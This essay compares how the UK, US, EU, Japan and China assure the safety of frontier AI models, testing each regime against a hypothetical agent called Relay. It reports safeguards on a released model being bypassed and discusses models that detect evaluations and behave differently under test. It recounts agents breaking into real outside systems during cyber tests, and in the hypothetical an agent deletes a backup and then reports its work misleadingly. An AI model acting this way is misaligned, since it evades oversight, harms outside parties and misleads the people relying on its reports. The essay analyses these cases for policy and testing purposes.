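Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law on independent testing in December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He fears that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acts alone, since the US and China dominate frontier development. The committee also notes that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, but it wants domestic powers alongside an international convention. The EU already sets conditions for the same companies, though its much larger market gives them more reason to accept those conditions.

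The UK government is considering narrower measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime to protect essential services from AI that escapes human control. Ministers are also looking at how to report near misses. They expect to work out the details with the operators who would have to carry out the measures, so some new duties might fall on an operator such as a hospital rather than on the company that made its model.

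### The US: voluntary testing

The American centre is part of NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear politics could influence the centre's findings, while others hope the White House connection will bring it more money.

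NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for informing the public about the tests.

President Trump added a second voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA to decide how capable at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests for this are classified. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

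The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to take part in the scheme, that its criteria may be too narrow and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The scheme would not cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking. Outsiders can't easily judge the rest of the framework, because the White House finalised it in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

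The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors, and NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The tests would stay secret, which makes them harder to game, but someone outside the NSA could check them.

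### How the US stopped two models anyway

The executive order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models, but the government has used export controls to restrict access to two of them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

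The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in showing this, but it also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejects more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

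If the hospital's supplier had built the message-sorting service on Fable 5, nurses would have lost it without warning on a Friday, even in a hospital outside the US. Export controls are a crude way to deal with a dangerous model. They depend on who uses it, and in this case they were imposed after the public already had access. Anthropic also had no published threshold to check the model against before release.

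Anthropic has since promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes a continuing risk that the government could switch the company's models off again whenever it sees fit. This risk gives developers a reason to cooperate with tests that are formally voluntary.

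### Three proposals in Congress

In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026), and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

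Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which has become law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They would not override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | A federal regulator with evaluations and a power to block models | No binding federal safety standards |
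| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The regulator would have to be able to assess every such model in time |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some unintended harm, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Still a discussion draft, and most measures would take 18 months to start |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original as a bipartisan bill with independent audits, incident reports and duties that increase with the developer's size. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state laws, but the revised version would leave those laws in force.

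Only the MONITOR Act would make every developer of an advanced model wait for permission. If officials can only block a model, they must notice the danger and act in time, so much depends on how good the evaluations are and whether a centre with $10 million a year could carry them out. None of the proposals is likely to take effect soon. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until mid-2028.

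Little of this came from the NIST risk framework. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, but under the executive order the NSA chooses the threshold and NIST is only one of the bodies consulted.

### Germany: rules from Brussels

The European Commission, rather than Germany, supervises frontier models under the EU AI Act. The Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. A German authority that needs help with such a model can ask the Commission to step in.

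The strictest of these rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that their most advanced capabilities will cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice can come before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

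A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and a company that does not sign has to show that it complies by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For each of four dangers, a signatory works through the same steps:

1. It defines levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and decides which levels are acceptable.
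2. It tests the model and usually brings in independent evaluators as well. It may skip the outsiders if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find anyone qualified.
3. It compares the results with its levels and leaves a margin for error.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.

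The four dangers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer makes the first judgement of what risk is acceptable, as it does for the residual risk of a high-risk system, but here a public authority receives the reasoning and can challenge it.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation through an interface or the source code, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need approval before release, so the Commission will usually act after people have started using the model. Withdrawing an open-weight model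 would do little to stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

This system is only loosely related to the Fraunhofer catalogue, because the catalogue reflects the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, after it became clear that a single model could serve thousands of products.

### Japan: advice without penalties

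Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. It set up a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and obliges businesses to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give guidance and advice. The Act contains no penalties and does not allow officials to inspect a frontier model or delay its release. Officials could still enforce other laws, such as those on privacy or copyright.

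Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 within a government agency that promotes information technology. It mainly publishes guides that companies can use to test their own systems. One lists ten things to evaluate, including harmful output, misuse, security, robustness and data quality. Another explains *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In October 2025 Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute, but the memorandum doesn't give the institute a general right to examine models.

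Japan's oversight of frontier models is closer to ordinary quality work than that of the other four countries. Robustness and data quality are also central to AIST's guideline, which the institute uses in its own guidebook on data. This approach suits Japan, where most firms build on foreign models. It offers less protection against models whose developers ignore the advice, particularly developers with no office in Japan.

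### China: binding tests for content, advice on catastrophe

China's internet regulator can keep a public chatbot off the market by not accepting its filing, but the published tests mostly cover forbidden content. Guidance on catastrophic dangers appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which is not legally binding. The national committee that drew up the framework with China's computer emergency response centre left these dangers out of the generative AI standard.

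The framework separates risks in the technology itself from those in its use and from wider effects on society. It also introduces principles for grading risks on a five-level scale, from low to extremely severe, based on where people use the system, how capable it is, and how widely they use it. A highly capable model that sorted messages for one hospital would therefore rank below the same model running power grids across the country. This approach makes sense for accidents but works less well for weapons, because a single user could do enormous damage with a model that hardly anyone else used.

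The framework describes how extremists could use a model to learn to design or make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. The first version, from 2024, already told developers to exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training. The framework also considers loss of control, in which a future system gathers outside resources, copies itself and competes with people for power. The 2025 version makes preventing loss of control one of its basic principles but gives no test or pass mark for either danger.

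The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is the country's closest counterpart to the British institute. It is a network of existing universities and research bodies that has so far mainly represented China in discussions with foreign experts. It has no power to require developers to hand over a model or to block a model's release.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks and stronger safety supervision. The article gives later rules a firmer legal basis but does not require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

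## What would each approach ask of a frontier developer, and where would it fail?

Suppose a company has trained Relay, a general-purpose *agent*, which carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. Given a goal, Relay plans the steps, writes and runs programs, uses websites and sends messages. One customer might use it to book flights, another to repair accounting software, and the hospital to sort patients' messages. Training ends on 1 March. The company's engineers start using Relay in their own work on 1 April, testers examine it in April and May, and the public gets access on 15 June.

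Government bodies could examine Relay under their own powers or agreements. The five approaches to quality and assurance would ask for something different:

| Approach | What someone would have to show | What this would catch | Assumption that breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: AIST | A product built on Relay meets requirements drawn from its purpose | Faults in a known job, such as booking the wrong appointment | Somebody knows the purpose |
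| Germany: Fraunhofer | The risks of one application are acceptable in all six dimensions | An unfair, unreliable or insecure application | Somebody can describe the inputs and the setting |
| UK: safety case | An argument, with evidence, that Relay is safe enough | Gaps in the company's reasoning | The claims stay true as Relay's abilities grow |
| US: NIST | The residual risk is within the company's own tolerance | Risks for which nobody was responsible | The company sets a sensible limit and keeps to it |
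| China: GB/T 45654 | At least 90 per cent of answers contain none of 31 risks | Forbidden content and needless refusals | The danger lies in what the model writes |

### Two methods that need a known use

In its 2025 guideline, AIST makes the developer of a foundation model responsible for the training data and the model, the firm that builds a product responsible for the product, and users responsible for not misusing it or relying on it too much. AIST concentrates on products because very few qualities matter in every use of a foundation model, and a model with only those qualities may still be unsuitable for a particular job.

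This is a good reason not to declare Relay suitable for every use. But every use requires a few qualities, including the ones that matter most for frontier systems. For example, no honest customer wants an agent that breaks into other people's computers, and the developer can test for that without knowing who the customers are.

AIST covers agents, and requires whoever builds an agent system to make sure that its planning and use of outside services work as expected. The hospital could let Relay label messages but not delete them. Relay's developer cannot impose that limit on every customer, because some will want an agent that deletes files.

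The guideline has much less on catastrophic dangers. AIST leaves malicious use largely aside because wrongdoers would ignore a guideline, but Relay's developer could still make the agent less useful to wrongdoers. The international report that supplied AIST's list of risks groups loss of control with malfunctions, such as faulty products and bias. AIST instead groups it with the effects of AI's spread through society, such as lost jobs and environmental damage, which it covers only in outline. The report's grouping better fits the events of summer 2026, when particular agents broke into outside systems during particular tests.

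The developer could also try AIST's older table of safety levels. Because a misused agent could kill people, the table would refer the developer to IEC 61508, however closely anyone supervised Relay. If the result was level 3 or 4, AIST would advise redesigning the whole system. For Relay, that might mean never connecting it to the controls of a power station. That restriction is sensible, but it doesn't address the risk of someone asking Relay for help in attacking a power station.

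Assessors using the Fraunhofer catalogue would start with a description of the application. Mock and colleagues relate this to the car industry's *operational design domain*, which sets out the conditions in which an automated car may drive. Testers can search those conditions systematically for weak points. It is practically impossible to write an equivalent for everything people might ask of a foundation model.

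The developer could still get a useful assessment of one product, such as its own coding assistant. But no number of such assessments would cover the attack on the power station, because no applicant would list it as an intended use. Customers may not do their share of the quality assurance either. Mock and colleagues warn that people can build services on foundation models so quickly that they do not always carry it out.

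### An argument that Relay cannot help an attacker

A British safety engineer could argue from Relay's abilities instead of listing its uses. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it is not capable enough. Somebody else has to decide what risk is acceptable, taking the benefits into account. The template states the limit on acceptable risk in words because Goemans, Buhl and colleagues think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably.

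For familiar kinds of attack, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer lists *risk models*, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. The developer concentrates on the easiest ones. If the model cannot help with the least sophisticated attack that would do harm, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.
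3. The developer chooses *proxy tasks*, such as hacking exercises on practice systems, and gives evidence that success in them indicates real ability.
4. Testers run the tasks in several ways, which may include experiments that measure how much the model helps people.
5. The developer shows that the model does not lift an attacker to a higher tier of skill. In the example, the next tier up is a "cybersecurity apprentice".

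Suppose there are 40 exercises. Non-experts solve 3 of them alone, and apprentices solve 15. With an early version of Relay, the non-experts solve 8, so the claim holds. With the version ready for release, they solve 17, so the claim is false.

Each step depends on an assumption, which the developer writes into the diagram as a *side-claim*. One is that the list of risk models is complete, and another is that the exercises resemble real attacks. The developer also records *defeaters*, which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. For example, the testers may have given Relay poor instructions, and a patient criminal might get more out of it. An assessor who saw only the score of 8 out of 40 would have to think of this possibility unprompted.

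Even if the risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control are each acceptable, the developer also needs to show that their total is acceptable.

Tests cannot show that a model is safe against kinds of attack that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues therefore rely on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the safety case, and evidence that the developer can respond effectively. A developer can respond much less effectively if people can download the model, so it must anticipate more before releasing one.

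### What happens once Relay has the ability

When the non-experts reach 17, better documents cannot fix the argument, and the developer needs a different one. Goemans and colleagues name two candidates. A *control* argument claims that existing safeguards stop the model from doing harm, so it requires evidence about those safeguards. A *trustworthiness* argument claims that the model could do harm but will consistently behave well, which requires evidence that good behaviour in tests will continue in use. The developer cannot reuse the hacking scores as proof of safety in either argument.

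The published safety arguments were always provisional. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument that a model is unable to cause harm, but does not claim that this argument would be sufficient even for near-term systems. By late 2026, a frontier developer would have great difficulty making that argument about cyberattacks, because several companies' models have entered real computer systems during tests.

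Developers already face a similar problem with AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case, with numbered claims, including one that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. But according to a commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to still show how capable they were. The company kept its rating of that risk at "low", but it had to rely more on other evidence.

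So Relay's developer should have the next argument ready before the current one fails. It could set a trigger at 12 exercises, below the apprentices' 15, and stop the release there until an assessor has accepted the replacement argument. The margin should depend on how fast new versions improve. If scores rise by nine exercises between versions, as in the example, a margin of three is too small.

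### Testing NIST's approach on a real threshold

NIST lets an organisation set its own risk tolerance. Frontier developers do something similar in their safety policies, which specify abilities or events that call for a new assessment or stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns AI that speeds up AI development, which could produce dangerous abilities faster than safeguards or regulators can keep up.

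Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power.

The company's statements in 2026 show how such a limit works in practice:

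- **14 August.** The public risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall factor above two plausible.
- **5 November.** METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of the private evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
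- **10 November.** Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models", not on its observations of current ones.

METR mainly complained that the August wording understated the acceleration. One of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

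The November statement can also confuse readers because, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company had reported a day earlier, in its document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the company was assessing one released model in the document and forecasting its own future progress in the prospectus. A limit that covers expectations is useful because it gives a company more time to prepare than waiting until it has observed a doubling, but outsiders can't easily check what a company expects.

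Anthropic did a lot right by NIST's standards. It wrote down a limit, measured its progress, let outsiders examine the result and announced that it had met the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing alarming information when it did not have to. But the case also shows four matters that NIST leaves to the developer.

The first decision is what to measure. In informal polls, staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. These figures measure different things, and a developer could choose whichever suited it.

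The measurement is also too rough to settle whether progress has passed the limit of a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR's main calculation gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 from uncertainty in the models' scores alone. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Somebody has to decide in advance how to treat a doubtful result, and a cautious company would act at the low end.

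The developer can also move the limit. Anthropic had updated this threshold since its previous risk report, in February. New evidence can justify a change, but if the company bound by the threshold also proposes and approves the change, an outsider can hardly tell whether it was made to correct the threshold or to suit the company.

Finally, the company decides how much evidence others see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, given what the threshold is for, but it leaves readers dependent on METR's judgement. METR itself worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D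 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should subpoena the full evidence. Officials could then check METR's conclusions without publishing the details. ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

### What a high pass rate would leave out

If the company offered Relay to the public in China, it would test Relay's answers against the 31 risks. If 990 of 1,000 answers passed, Relay would be far above the 90 per cent mark. Officials would learn a good deal about whether Relay produces forbidden content, but almost nothing about whether it could break into a bank's computer systems.

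Part of the problem is that the standard covers services that generate "content", but an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. If a customer asks Relay to free up space on the hospital's server, Relay might delete the only backup of the patients' messages and then report, "The server now has 400 gigabytes free." That report would be true and contain none of the 31 risks.

An average score is also a poor guide to ability. If Relay breaks into a system in 1 of 100 attempts, it scores 99 per cent on a test that counts every failed break-in as safe, but an attacker can run it 100 times in an afternoon. For a dangerous ability, testers need to know the best the model can do with a skilled and persistent user.

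Tests of dangerous abilities could copy one feature of the Chinese test. In CSET's translation, its question bank consists of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". A clean score is therefore informative, because the questions were hard enough to produce a bad one. Relay's testers should likewise confirm that their hacking exercises are solvable, for instance by having human experts complete them. Otherwise, Relay may fail an exercise only because the exercise was broken.

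### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All five approaches use test results to predict behaviour in use. These predictions become less reliable if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

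A small calculation shows how misleading the results could be. Suppose Relay misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks but in only 0.1 per cent of tasks that it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 90 per cent of tests. The rate that testers observe is:

observed rate = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

The estimate of 0.29 per cent is about a seventh of the true rate of 2 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. Secret test data would not help much either, because a model may recognise a test from its style without having seen the questions.

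The figures above are invented, and a sign that a model recognises a test does not prove that its behaviour changes. Testers can check this by making some tests more realistic and comparing the results. Until they do, a trustworthiness argument for Relay has a large defeater. So does an inability argument, because a model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities might score below its real level.

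### When the test does the damage

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR has since investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet.

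Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that its models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. The models acted as if a real situation were a test, which is the reverse of the mistake in the calculation above. A model that treats tests and reality differently can therefore do harm by mistaking either for the other.

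For Relay, this means that the tests behind the 14 June verdict could harm somebody in April, two months before the release that most of the assurance work is supposed to inform. The victim might be a company that had never heard of Relay. Even a perfect verdict would come too late to prevent that harm.

The template for cyber risk covers the decision to deploy, though Goemans and colleagues note that earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, also need assurance. Older safety practice already covers the period before deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers work on from the start of a system's development until they take it out of service. Under that practice, Relay's developer would need an accepted argument for internal testing before 1 April and a wider one before 15 June.

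### What each approach could still contribute

The incidents show that the AIST and Fraunhofer methods are more useful here than they first seem. Nobody can list all the uses of Relay, but a test of Relay has a known purpose, users and setting, and so does the engineers' own use of it. The developer can assess each as a separate application with these methods, even though they were little help for Relay as a whole.

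In an AIST analysis of a hacking exercise, the developer would list the conditions that might arise, including a failure of the isolation that is supposed to keep Relay off the internet. The developer would then set a level according to the worst harm and whether anyone could intervene. AIST's levels rise when supervision falls, which is appropriate here because an exercise that runs overnight with nobody watching should need stronger barriers than one with an engineer at the controls. The Fraunhofer catalogue would add a written record of the evidence that the barriers work.

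Safety cases could make a developer's reasoning easier to challenge. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. A reviewer can make such an objection only if the developer has stated which evidence supports which claim.

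But reviewers need access as well as a clear argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, Relay's developer should agree to publication before it knows the result of the review.

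The developer could borrow from China the idea of having somebody else choose the sample. If outsiders drew it from real work instead of special tests, they would see how Relay behaves in normal use, and Relay would be less likely to recognise that it was being tested. Suppose the engineers give Relay 100,000 tasks between 1 April and 15 June. If outsiders examined 3,000 at random and found no serious misbehaviour, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. This assumes that they would notice misbehaviour when they saw it, and even then the result would be nowhere near enough to rule out a catastrophe.

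Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let an outside group, METR, study the risks from agents inside their own organisations, in a pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Sampling can also show whether a safeguard is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. A company can have an excellent policy on filters and still miss such a fault, because the policy describes only what should happen. If an outsider had tested every route into the model each week with a few requests that the filters were supposed to block, the first week's results would probably have revealed the fault.

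NIST's framework would be most useful for getting the developer to name the responsible people in advance. For each test of Relay, one person should have the authority to stop it and another the duty to warn any outside organisation it affects. For each threshold, somebody should decide whether Relay has crossed it, and the policy should state what happens next. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is also a co-founder. A founder knows the company well but has a large stake in its success, which matters most when the estimate is 1.97 and the limit is 2. Relay's developer could give close decisions to somebody with no such stake, but NIST's framework would not require it to.
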